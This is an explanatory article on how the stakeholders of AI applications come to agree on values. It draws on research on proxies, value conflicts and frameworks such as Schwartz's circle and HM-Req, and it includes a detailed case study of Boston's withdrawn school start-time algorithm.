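# Agreement on values among the stakeholders of AI applications

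## Stakeholders, values and value systems

Stakeholder alignment is agreement among the people with a stake in an AI application about the values it should serve. The agreement need only go far enough for the parties to accept the design. Those parties usually include the organisation that commissions the system, the team that builds it, the staff who work with it, and the people affected by its output, such as patients, tenants or schoolchildren. They often want different things, and a design can rarely satisfy all of them. Researchers in computer science, software engineering, philosophy and psychology study how such disagreements arise, how to find out what each party values, and how to turn those values into something an engineer can build.

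### Where values enter a design

A hospital might want software that uses a new emergency patient's age, symptoms and vital signs to assign the patient a place in the queue. Even if everyone on the project wants shorter waits for those who most need care, the team still faces several choices that data alone cannot settle.

The hospital's records do not measure need for care directly, so the team has to predict something they do record, such as death within a day, admission to a ward or the cost of treatment. A tool that predicts death will give low priority to a patient in agony from a kidney stone. A tool that predicts admission will favour the kinds of patients the hospital has tended to admit. If the team instead trains the software on the urgency scores that nurses gave past patients, it will reproduce the nurses' judgement, including any habit of underrating certain people's complaints.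 In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) calls such substitutes proxies and finds them at every stage of development. The task stands in for a real-world problem, the objective function (the quantity that training optimises) for the true goal, and the data for the world. His main example is predictive policing, where developers use arrest records to forecast crime, although arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime.

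Stakeholders may also disagree about how to weigh the tool's errors. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 arrivals are true emergencies. With a strict cut-off, the tool flags 80 patients, catching 40 of the emergencies and raising 40 false alarms. With a looser one, it flags 200, catching 48 and raising 152 false alarms. The looser cut-off finds eight more emergencies but raises 112 more false alarms, so a hospital that chooses it is treating one missed emergency as at least as bad as fourteen false alarms. In general, if a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, flagging a patient whose probability of being an emergency is *p* makes sense when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is fourteen times *F*, the cut-off is one in fifteen, or about 7 per cent. Somebody has to supply *M* and *F*, and the nurse who runs to each false alarm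 may not supply the same figures as the patient's family. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that false positives and false negatives in health care generally have different consequences, and that designers decide better when they connect each consequence to the value it affects.

Before all of this comes the decision to build the tool at all. The hospital could have hired two more nurses.

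### Stakeholders, values, preferences and interests

A stakeholder is anyone who commissions, builds, runs or uses an AI application, or is affected by it. Direct stakeholders, such as the triage nurse, operate the system or receive its output. Indirect stakeholders, such as the patient in the waiting room or the ambulance crew, are affected by the system without using it. The deployer is the institution that puts the application to use, in this case the hospital, and is often separate from the developer.

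Sources differ on who counts as a stakeholder. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) recommends including those who cannot express themselves, such as animals and nature. Tzeng and Dignum list users, deployers, affected individuals, vulnerable groups, policymakers and the majority of society. Most research has considered fewer groups. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that they concentrated on developers and users.

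A value is something a person or group considers important and uses to judge options, such as privacy or fairness. McKinlay and colleagues found that the literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they propose separating the terms. In their scheme, values are the most general, people form goals from their values in a particular setting, and preferences rank the available options based on both. The distinction between values and preferences matters in practice because the same preference can rest on different values. A nurse may prefer the loose cut-off because she cares about patients or because she fears blame for a miss. A designer who records only the preference will not know what the nurse would want if the hospital changed its rules on blame.

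An interest, by contrast, is whatever would benefit a party, whether or not that party has thought about it. An unconscious patient has an interest in quick treatment, and the vendor has an interest in selling the tool to other hospitals.

A value system consists of the values a person or group holds, what each value means in a given setting, and how the values are ranked or weighted when they conflict. A poster in the hospital lobby that reads "safety, fairness, efficiency" lists values without giving their meanings or order. Computer scientists have also defined value systems mathematically. In some theories, including the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, some values inherently oppose others. Most of the papers in the 2025 review relied on Schwartz's theory.

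### Two questions under one word

In AI research, "alignment" usually refers to whether a machine acts in accordance with human intentions or values. Whether stakeholders agree on what the machine should do is a separate question, and either kind of alignment can exist without the other. A hospital's nurses, managers and patients might agree on a cut-off for flagging emergencies, but the software might still miss cases it should have caught. Or the software might follow the vendor's specification exactly, but the nurses might ignore the software because nobody asked them what it should do.

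Researchers also distinguish normative alignment, which means deciding what values a system should follow, from technical alignment, which means getting it to follow them. McKinlay and colleagues found far more work on technical alignment. Their sample somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because they searched only papers tagged as computer science and, in a later round of screening, favoured papers about implementation over papers about governance. Still, they warn that a team that treats the two as separate jobs can end up with principles too abstract to implement, or can faithfully implement a principle it has misunderstood.

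Agreement also comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what is at stake. McKinlay and colleagues contrast an image generator whose style some users dislike with a sentencing tool that leads to longer jail terms for one group. The defendants' objection counts against the system in a way that the users' does not, because the harm to defendants is severe and they cannot go elsewhere, as the users can.

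### Conflicts over weight, meaning and authority

A value conflict occurs when a design choice serves one stakeholder's values but sets back another's. Stakeholders may conflict for very different reasons, and a remedy that works for one kind of conflict can be useless for another.

Stakeholders often share values but weigh them differently. For example, nurses and managers both want safety and short queues but disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one emergency. They can compromise, perhaps by setting the cut-off for an alarm between the two they proposed, but only if both sides are willing to trade one value against another. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), a study of AI practitioners, found that end users saw values such as fairness as beyond compromise, while practitioners saw them as flexible. Because teams had no structure for working through such conflicts,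 they often gave them low priority and ended the discussion without resolving them.

In other cases the parties use the same word for different things. Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes its region and also brings jobs. One resident defends it and another opposes it, both appealing to the good of the community. They lack a shared grounding, which is an account of what the value means in this setting that lets people tell which option serves it better. "Fairness" in the triage tool could mean that the software misses emergencies equally often in every ethnic group, or that patients with the same symptoms always get the same place in the queue, and one design may be unable to do both. Meanings can also change after launch. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a product built around "ownership". The word might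 at first mean that users can customise and control the product, and later, as patterns of use emerge, that they can see and correct what it does.

The parties may also disagree about who has the right to decide. Suppose the nurses accept the cut-off but object that the vendor chose it. Changing the cut-off would not resolve their objection. LaCroix insists on distinguishing such conflicts over authority and representation from disagreements about values in the abstract. He adds that the people a system affects often cannot inspect it, challenge its decisions or influence its objectives, so disputes about authority are often also disputes about access to information.

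Actual disputes tend to mix these kinds of disagreement. A dispute about how much weight to give each value can become one about who has the authority to decide, once the losing side concludes that nobody was listening.

### Why "the values of humanity" is too coarse a target

LaCroix argues that designing for values that everyone holds cannot avoid these problems. He borrows the term "principal" from economics, where it means a person on whose behalf someone else acts. A shareholder, for example, is the principal of a company's manager. An AI system has many principals and can serve one well and another badly, so "aligned" always means aligned relative to somebody.

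The argument starts from a definition of "human values" as the specific preferences that all people share. Because people value conflicting things, each additional person shrinks this set, and once everyone is included it is effectively empty. Only terms as abstract as justice, fairness or welfare are universal, and they are too vague to serve as an objective for a machine, so designers cannot build a system to follow the values of humanity. LaCroix would instead have them ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

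LaCroix's argument is weakest in assuming that a common target must consist of values everyone shares. Aggregation, the combining of several people's values or rankings into one decision rule, can produce a definite target without unanimity, as when voters with no shared first choice elect a government. LaCroix cites methods that model several evaluators separately or support structured deliberation. But aggregation supports his case as much as it weakens it, because choosing the rule for combining the answers is a value-laden decision, and the outcome reflects that rule and the people included rather than humanity as a whole. Coarse values may also constrain design more than he allows, since "do not sort patients by race" rules out some designs even if it doesn't determine which one to use.

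A stronger reply is that people who disagree about values can agree on a fair procedure for settling their disagreements. LaCroix grants that this can reduce conflict over authority. He doubts that it is enough, because the proxies may still be poor, outsiders may still be unable to see what the system does, and some participants in real institutions will have more power and expertise than others under any procedure.

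He also expects the difficulty to grow with a system's generality, the breadth of its deployment and the diversity of its stakeholders. He attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, to its tightly specified objective and small number of direct stakeholders. He presents this relationship as a structural claim, not a theorem, and gives no measurements. If he is right, stakeholders are more likely to agree on a hospital's triage tool than on a general-purpose chatbot.

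### Are frameworks for describing value systems lacking?

The World Economic Forum's white paper *AI Value Alignment* (2024) called for clear and standardised approaches. Tzeng and Dignum write that no consensus exists on how to model values that depend on one another, conflict or are hard to compare. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that standard software quality models cover properties such as security but leave out the values, such as privacy, that make people want those properties. Value sensitive design, an established method for bringing stakeholders' values into technology, is good at finding out what people value. In their view, however, it leaves the results largely qualitative, with no concrete way to turn them into system properties or to reason about trade-offs between groups with unequal power.

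They therefore ask for systems in which designers

- capture values at the cultural, organisational and individual level,
- record each value explicitly and trace it to design decisions and outcomes,
- make values comparable, so that stakeholders can negotiate trade-offs,
- judge the system by how it realises values in its behaviour, and
- keep revising the values after launch.

This short workshop paper argues from existing literature, and its requirements describe what a framework should do without supplying one. Many lists of values, workshop methods and computational models already exist, so the complaint is best read narrowly, as being about the lack of a single description that stakeholders can recognise as their own and engineers can measure and build against.

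The 2025 review gives this some empirical support. McKinlay and colleagues found no research that explicitly tried to improve how people express their values, goals or preferences, although people are known to struggle with this. Most papers dealt with alignment between two agents, typically one human and one machine, so they rarely addressed aggregation across a group. Researchers usually tested their methods in simulations they had designed themselves, without shared scenarios that would allow comparison, and only two studies had people explore or interact with a system in a way relevant to alignment. Non-Western ethics was largely absent. The search covered English-language work up to November 2023 in a database that omits many computer science conferences and workshops, so some of these gaps may be smaller than they appeared, and some may have closed since.

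### Disagreement inside organisations

Even colleagues who work on the same product for the same employer can hold different values, and there is some evidence that this harms them. Lenberg, Feldt and Wallgren Tengberg (2018), in *Misaligned Values in Software Engineering Organizations*, interviewed 14 engineers and managers and then surveyed 184 people in 27 teams across seven departments of six large companies. The survey was about software development in general, not AI. It asked which values people would prefer their organisation to have, under four headings: collaborate, create, compete and control. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the answers was explained by which team a person belonged to. A share near zero means that the teams' answers differ little on average.

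Departments whose teams were more divided rated themselves as less effective. The correlation was −0.92 for division over competing and −0.89 for division over collaborating, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. Trust between units was also lower in more divided departments (−0.89 for competing). Agreement among individuals, regardless of team, had a weaker and less consistent relation to performance. Project records from some of the departments were consistent with the self-ratings. The department that rated itself least effective had met a quarter of its schedule and cost targets on its last four projects, while one with much less division had met all of its targets.

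The interviews suggest that people in divided departments passed decisions up to managers and waited because they could not predict what other groups would decide. Upper managers doubted the self-organising teams that engineers and their immediate managers wanted. At one company, "agile", the development method everyone claimed to follow, had come to mean so many things that management banned the word. Such differences stayed hidden because nobody raised them. One participant said that "talking about values falls into the same category as talking about feelings."

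Lenberg and colleagues rightly call their findings preliminary. Each correlation is based on seven data points, and only five of the sixteen correlations between division and performance were statistically significant. The departments were all in Sweden, the researchers recruited them through existing contacts, and managers chose which teams could take part. Failing projects may also cause disagreement rather than result from it. The researchers suspect that a moderate level of disagreement is better for a company than perfect harmony, but they have not tested this.

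There is less evidence about AI companies, and it comes from employees. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) reports on three workshops held in 2021 with 19 AI practitioners. Two had quit jobs over values. One felt the business depended on customers not knowing what they were buying, and the other had spent about six months trying to get an employer to fix a flawed piece of research. Many described pressure to put speed before quality, and many said their organisations cared only about what was legal. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and one person coded the transcripts, so the workshops show that such clashes occur but give little indication of how often.

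Employees cannot always get a company to act on their values. Ryan and colleagues recall that in 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's AI work for the Pentagon, and Google halted the contract. After the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left the company in a dispute over a critical paper, about as many employees and some 4,000 outside supporters signed another letter, but Google did not heed it.

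## Boston's school start times, a computed schedule withdrawn after protest

Objections from outside an organisation can also end a project. In December 2017 Boston Public Schools published new start times for most of the city's 125 public schools, computed with an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Parents protested, and fifteen days later the district withdrew the schedule, although it had spent about a year asking families and staff what they wanted.

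The algorithm used optimisation rather than machine learning. The researchers wrote a formula that gave every possible schedule a score, and their program searched for schedules with good scores. A machine-learning system instead finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions.

### The old schedule and the goals for a new one

Boston had last set its start times in 1990, when it put schools into three groups that began at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were meant to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced this, according to *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), by the algorithm's designers, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin. By 2017, 74 per cent of high-school students started before 8, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils got out after 4, and parents complained that children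 had to walk home in the dark, as Boston.com reported in *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*. Elementary schools also tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time.

In late 2016 the district began consulting the public. Its survey found that parents and staff most often preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but that families disagreed even within a single school. Satisfying more of them would have been expensive, since each extra point on the researchers' satisfaction score could require dozens more buses. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that people with competing personal priorities often agree on broader goals, and the consultation produced four:

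- start more high-school students after 8,
- dismiss fewer elementary pupils after 4,
- give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and
- save money on buses and spend it in classrooms.

The district wanted to do all of this equitably. In *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ellen Goodman notes that officials also considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but ranked this goal below the others.

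In 2017 the district held a public competition, with $15,000 in prize money, for programs to route buses and choose start times. Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won both parts. The district first used their routing program with the existing start times and cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent that autumn, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The program's routes needed 530 buses instead of 650. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year to ease the transition, but it did not plan to phase in the new start times.

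### How the program weighed the goals

A Boston school bus carries pupils from one school at a time, but it can serve up to three schools in a morning if their start times are far enough apart. Suppose a district has 30 busloads of pupils, with ten arriving at each of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Ten buses can carry everyone. If the ten high-school busloads move from 7:30 to 8:30 and nothing else changes, 20 busloads arrive at 8:30 and the district needs 20 buses. To manage with ten, it has to move ten busloads of younger children into the empty 7:30 slot. Boston also wanted fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4, which gave it a reason to move schools out of the latest slot. Together these goals pushed some elementary schools' start times to 7:15.

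The program handled such trade-offs by adding up two kinds of cost. If *t*(*S*) is the start time of school *S*, then

total cost = Σ *a*(*S*, *t*(*S*)) + Σ *b*(*S*, *t*(*S*), *S*′, *t*(*S*′)).

The first sum runs over schools. For a high school, *a* might be the number of students if the school starts before 8, and zero otherwise. The second sum runs over pairs of schools, and *b* is high when their locations and start times make it hard for one bus to serve both. Policymakers choose the weight each goal gets in these sums. Doubling the weight on late dismissals, for example, makes the program accept more expensive bus routes to avoid them. The program begins with some schedule, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for those schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until it can't find any more improvements.

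The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district and found that Boston could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary dismissals at little or no financial cost. But none of the four goals penalized a schedule for starting a six-year-old's school day at 7:15 or for shifting a family's morning by two hours. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the researchers could have added limits on such outcomes.

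### The schedule and the protest

On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the four goals as policy, and the next day the district published the new schedule. It planned to change start times at 105 schools, or 84 per cent, by a median of one hour. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27 per cent to over 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils dismissed after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 to 15 per cent. Seventeen elementary schools would move by two hours or more. Roy Lincoln Karp, a parent writing in *BPS Parent*, counted that the number starting at 7:15 a.m. would rise from 6 to 29.

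The change was drastic for some families. Jovani Fox, a single mother, told a public meeting that her five-year-old's school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 (Dorchester Reporter, 2017). Her daughter would have to get up at 5. School would end at 1:15, so Fox would have to pay for care until 6.

More than 80 people signed up to complain at the School Committee's meeting on 13 December, according to WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). An online petition gathered over 8,000 signatures. Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider, and one of them, Michelle Wu, proposed that no school's start time move by more than an hour in a year. Superintendent Tommy Chang at first defended the policy and called ten public meetings. On 22 December he withdrew the schedule, writing to families that it had "caused a more significant disruption to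 family schedules than we intended".

### What the consultation missed

The consultation had reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. Goodman argues in the second part of her essay, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, that the consultation failed because the district asked people about their goals in the abstract. Families could not try out the model, and nobody had explained how the new times would affect their own children. The competition's rules did not call for a tool that would let the public try the model.

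The Boston Education Justice Alliance, in an article republished by the Boston Teachers Union, conceded that most parents at the meetings had supported later high-school starts. But the district had not asked them whether they would accept earlier elementary starts in return. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reported that few parents had understood that the first change would lead to the second. A parent could sincerely support later starts for teenagers and still refuse to put a six-year-old on a bus at 6:30.

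The survey had asked a more concrete question, which start times people preferred, and most people's answers were far from 7:15. The researchers had good reason not to treat those answers as votes, since no affordable schedule could satisfy them all. But it looked to parents as if the district had ignored them. Karp quotes one who told the committee, "you can't ask us what we want, then do what you want".

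Everyone accepted the policy's goal of giving priority to children with special needs, but the district and the families could mean different things by it. At the Henderson Inclusion School in Dorchester, where about 42 per cent of the 852 students had special needs, the policy would have moved the start from 8:30 to 7:15. Officials said the earlier buses were more reliable. Parents said that getting a disabled child ready took much longer and that their children could not cope with such an early start. Karp, whose three-year-old had to be fed by tube, writes that the district told its advisory council of special-education parents about the policy only two days before announcing it.

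Better information might have prevented some of this. The Globe later published a simulation that showed readers the trade-offs among cost, parents' preferences and student health, and Ito thinks it would have been extremely useful from the start. He believes that people who understood the program's goals would have judged the new schedule better overall. But he doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily, and compares them to people in a study who approved of self-driving cars that sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians but would not buy one. Goodman likewise accepts that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, however well the district explained it. Some parents will object more strongly once a simulation shows them what they would lose.

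### Who protested, and what equity meant

Ito at first sided with the protesters and signed an article criticising the city. He changed his mind after the designers showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were white, in a district where only about 15 per cent of families were white. The designers believed they had corrected an unfair schedule and the families who benefited from the old one had defeated them. Ito adds that families happy with the new times probably paid less attention.

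Some of the district's data supports this reading. WGBH reported that 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m. under the old schedule, compared with 31 per cent of Black and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the new schedule, just under half of each group would have started that early. Families at schools with more disadvantaged pupils had also been less likely to answer the survey, so the most vocal families may not have been typical.

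But the opposition was broader than the photograph suggests. Teachers at a school in Mattapan objected to moving its start time from 7:30 to 9:30. The Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, and an East Boston community group also opposed the plan. In their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the groups supported later high-school starts but argued that the burden would fall mainly on families of colour. More than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8 or after 9, times most parents disliked. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, and less able to pay for care after a school day that ended at 1:15.

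Both sides could cite accurate figures because they were describing different groups of children. Goodman reports that, across all grades, about 54 per cent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 under the plan. Under the old schedule, the highest share for any group was 39 per cent, among white students. High-school students would have gained a great deal. Among elementary pupils, the plan would have narrowed the racial gap by giving every group more early starts. A parents' group, QUEST, asked whether a plan that "equitably distributes hardship" was a good one.

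The parties also did not agree on what equity meant. Goodman writes that it could mean equal shares of the unpopular times, equal shares of the disruption, or times that reflect each group's needs. The district counted how many pupils in each group got each time, but the civil rights groups wanted to know what burden those times would place on a family. Amsterdam faced a similar choice between measures of fairness in its welfare check, discussed later.

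The photograph shows who came to a protest, and the joint statement gives the position of three organisations. Neither shows what most Black, Latino and Asian families thought of the schedule. But the evidence rules out the simplest version of the designers' reading, that only privileged families had reason to object.

### What happened next

The district kept the new bus routes, which it estimated had saved $3 million to $5 million. But MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* reported in 2019 that a new superintendent was worried about persistently late buses and planned to review the whole system. Chang had left about six months after withdrawing the schedule. He had promised new start times for later years, but Goodman writes that Boston quickly abandoned the project. The dispute also spread from start times to who should control the schools. In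 December 2018 the city council held a hearing on replacing the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, with an elected one. A founder of a parents' group formed to fight the schedule complained that families felt unheard, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*.

In San Francisco, Delarue and Martin stopped looking for the best schedule and looked for many that were good enough, Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches. A simpler estimate of bus costs let them compute a schedule in tens of seconds, instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. Officials could then tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see the best remaining options. The district changed the start times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin. A survey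 a year later suggested that most elementary-school parents and staff approved.

San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked, so the tools may explain only part of its success. A state law required later starts for older students, and families had to rearrange their mornings anyway when schools reopened after online classes during the pandemic. The spreadsheet was also mainly for policymakers, and parents had less control than the stakeholders of a Pittsburgh food charity, discussed later, who voted on the allocation rule itself.

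The lesson applies to machine learning because developers of learned systems, such as the hospital's triage tool, also have to choose and weigh goals. Boston's choices were explicit weights in a formula, which officials could have published and changed, but in a trained model such choices are spread across the objective function and the selection of training data, where even the deployer may struggle to find them.

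Language models may make it easier for people to explore their options before a decision. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested this on a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. One language model proposed schedules, and another played a stakeholder, such as a principal or parent, whose preferences followed a hidden formula. The first model found the schedule that scored highest under that formula in 65 per cent of conversations, but in only 17 per cent of single exchanges, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start. Each simulated stakeholder had fixed preferences and negotiated with nobody else, so the experiment tested how well a model can discover what one person wants, whereas Boston's district had to choose one schedule for thousands of families who wanted different things.

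## Value lists and maps used in design

Boston's four goals left out things that mattered a great deal to families. Designers can guard against such omissions by going through an existing list of values with each group of stakeholders. Psychologists have compiled these lists for decades. AI researchers have adapted them, and some have added a map showing which values tend to conflict.

### Schwartz's circle of ten values

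Most of these schemes go back to Shalom Schwartz's theory. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten kinds of value that people in all cultures recognise. They fall into four groups:

- openness to change: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation and hedonism,
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition,
- self-enhancement: achievement and power,
- self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people close by) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature).

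Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one action can often serve both. A nurse who seeks promotion, for example, may gain both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when someone leaves a permanent post for a job abroad and gains stimulation but gives up security. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience these conflicts, and that some clashes between specific values, such as power and universalism or tradition and hedonism, are nearly universal. He is describing conflict within a person who tries to pursue both values, which doesn't imply that someone who prizes tradition will quarrel with someone who prizes pleasure.

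Schwartz developed four questionnaires to measure the ten values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate a list of values directly. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they instead read descriptions of people, such as one who looks for adventure, and rate how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey uses a short version of this questionnaire, as Schwartz notes in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*. The circle comes from people's ratings of 56 specific values, such as freedom, obedience and wealth. Schwartz correlated the ratings and used a statistical procedure to place the values on a plane, so that values with similar patterns of ratings lay close together. Freedom and creativity, both forms of self-direction, lie on the opposite side of the map from obedience and national security.

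In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), Schwartz reports that findings from 82 countries support the theory across cultures. Individuals differ greatly in which values they put first, but the average order is similar in most societies. A hospital therefore can't infer a patient's priorities from the national average, and the priorities of two nurses on the same ward may differ more than the averages of two countries. Schwartz also reports that the theory had led to hundreds of studies, most of them relating people's values to their attitudes, behaviour or background. Because that research concerns what people value in life generally, it gives designers good reason to trust Schwartz's circle of values as a description of human motives, but much less reason to expect it to predict a dispute over software.

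### A similar circle for algorithmic systems

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) keeps the circle but fills it with eleven values from AI ethics documents, arranged along two axes. On one axis, privacy, security and performance are opposite transparency and explainability. On the other, fairness, non-discrimination and respect for the public interest are opposite human control, human agency and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision).

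Each value comes with criteria, and with evidence a team can produce to show that a system meets them. Privacy has six criteria, including consent and the right to have one's data erased. The evidence might be a signed consent form, a statement of how long the company keeps the data, or a procedure that obscures personal details. For fairness, much of the evidence is numerical, such as error rates for different groups.

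The framework also sorts stakeholders into four audiences: developers, auditors, experts in the field where the system will work, and the people it makes decisions about. Yurrita and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary team whose software accepts or rejects life insurance applications. The developers and auditors can use a program that calculates how an applicant would have to differ to be accepted. Doctors, insurance experts and applicants instead get plain answers to questions such as "why?" and "why not?". But some explanation methods compare the applicant with people in the training data, which risks exposing those people's medical records. Because privacy and explainability are opposite each other on the circle, the team has some warning of this problem before choosing a method.

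Schwartz calculated the positions on his map from people's ratings, whereas Yurrita and colleagues assigned theirs after reading the ethics literature. Their circle shows where researchers expect values to conflict, and a team that relied on it could miss other conflicts. For example, a hospital has to record patients' ethnicity to check whether a triage tool makes more errors for some ethnic groups. This sets fairness against privacy, even though the two lie on different axes. The framework lists eight criteria for fairness, and Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that a system cannot satisfy some definitions of fairness at the same time. They also accept criticism of choosing values in advance, do not claim that their list is universal, and say that the framework still needs testing in different settings.

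Matching tools to audiences turned up many programs that help developers and auditors examine fairness, but few ways of explaining fairness to the people a system evaluates. In a negotiation, these people would therefore often have less information than the other parties, even though they have the most at stake.

### ValueCompass and its four settings

Another approach is to keep Schwartz's values but ask about them in a specific setting. The ValueCompass questionnaire does this for four uses of AI: helping to write a novel, monitoring pupils' attention in class, deciding on housing assistance, and helping doctors with diagnosis. Respondents read a short scenario and rate from −2 to 2 whether the AI should uphold each value. They can instead mark a value as irrelevant.

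For the first version, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*, searched 518 papers for values missing from Schwartz's theory. They found eleven, including truthfulness, interpretability and prudence, and merged similar items to reach a list of 49. Prudence and truthfulness were among the values that 72 survey respondents endorsed most strongly, and a designer using only Schwartz's list would not have asked about them.

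The revised version, *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), nevertheless dropped the additions and returned to Schwartz's 56 values. It surveyed 112 people in seven countries. When they described in their own words what AI should uphold, 27 mentioned fairness or bias, 19 trustworthiness, 10 accuracy and 8 transparency. Neither accuracy nor transparency is among the 56.

Both versions conclude that people's values for AI depend on the setting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the first survey, the average rating across all 49 values was 0.45 for education, 0.52 for health care, 0.67 for writing and 0.69 for the public sector. One group of 36 people rated the first two settings, and a different group of 36 rated the last two. The large gap between health care and writing may therefore reflect a difference between the groups. The first group's ratings for education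 and health care differed slightly, and the second group's ratings for writing and the public sector did not differ significantly. The correlations between settings were also 0.92 or higher, so values rated highly in one setting tended to be rated highly in the others. The setting may change how strongly people endorse values overall but barely change how they rank them.

The revision also compared people's answers with those of five language models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the best model averaged 0.53 across the seven countries, and every model scored lowest for India. But only four people answered for each setting in each country, which is too few to show what Indians in general want from a medical AI. Shen and colleagues note that the sample may not capture global diversity and that they recorded values at only one point in time.

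### HM-Req and the conflict score

Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser (2026), in *HM-Req*, use Schwartz's map to calculate how far apart two stakeholders are. Their method is for systems in which machines monitor people, such as robots that share a factory floor with workers. The team writes each monitoring requirement in a restricted form of English and lists the stakeholders it concerns. Each stakeholder then picks one of the 56 values and adds a sentence explaining the choice. A program measures the straight-line distance between two stakeholders' values on the map and rescales it from 0, for no conflict, to 1, for the most distant pair:

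conflict score = distance between the two values ÷ largest distance between any two values.

In the main example, the system tracks workers by GPS while they are in dangerous areas. The worker chooses freedom because he does not want to be identified while being tracked. The manager chooses authority because the system would help find out who was accountable for an accident. The product owner, who is responsible for what the software should do, wants to protect workers' health. The worker and the manager get a score of 0.55, and the manager and the product owner about 0.27. Because 0.55 is in the highest quarter of all possible scores, the team would begin with the worker and the manager.

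The number means only that their chosen values lie farther apart than most pairs do, not that the two have a 55 per cent chance of a dispute. A team with a hundred monitoring requirements could use the scores, as Pfister and colleagues intend, to decide which ones to discuss first. They call the score a naive baseline and warn that a conflict is possible even when the score is low, and that a high score does not make a requirement unacceptable.

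The warning is reasonable because the score depends on which label a stakeholder picks, and the same concern can fit several labels. The manager's wish to find out who was accountable could go under "responsible" or "social order" as easily as under "authority". Either choice would probably change the score, although the manager would still want the same data. Two managers who both chose "authority" would score 0, even if they disagreed about which of them should control the tracking records.

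The score also does not depend on the requirement itself. Suppose the team agreed to store locations without names and to reveal a name only after an accident. This might satisfy both the worker and the manager, but their score would still be 0.55. The calculation also leaves out what each party stands to lose. The worker may fear being dismissed for taking breaks, while the manager may lose only a convenient way to investigate accidents.

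A deeper problem is that HM-Req applies Schwartz's oppositions to two people, although they describe competing motives within one person. On his circle, the worker's value, self-direction, is directly opposite the product owner's value, security. But the product owner wants to keep the worker from being hurt, which the worker may well want too. The manager's value, power, is opposite universalism, which nobody in the example chose.

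So far the evidence that the method helps is mostly first impressions. Of 17 researchers and engineers who looked at the program that displays the scores, 16 thought it could be useful, and most thought it would help stakeholders negotiate. None of them used it to settle a real dispute. Pfister and colleagues also lacked Schwartz's original data, which makes the distances imprecise, and they say the score needs testing in real projects. The sentence each stakeholder writes may prove more useful than the score, since the others can learn from it what the worker is worried about.

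### The thirteen values of value sensitive design

Value sensitive design offers a simpler aid, a list of thirteen values that system design often affects: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. The list has no map and doesn't show which values oppose each other. It is much closer to the concerns of software design than Schwartz's list, and includes informed consent but not religious devotion. Designers who follow the method are also supposed to ask stakeholders directly about their values.

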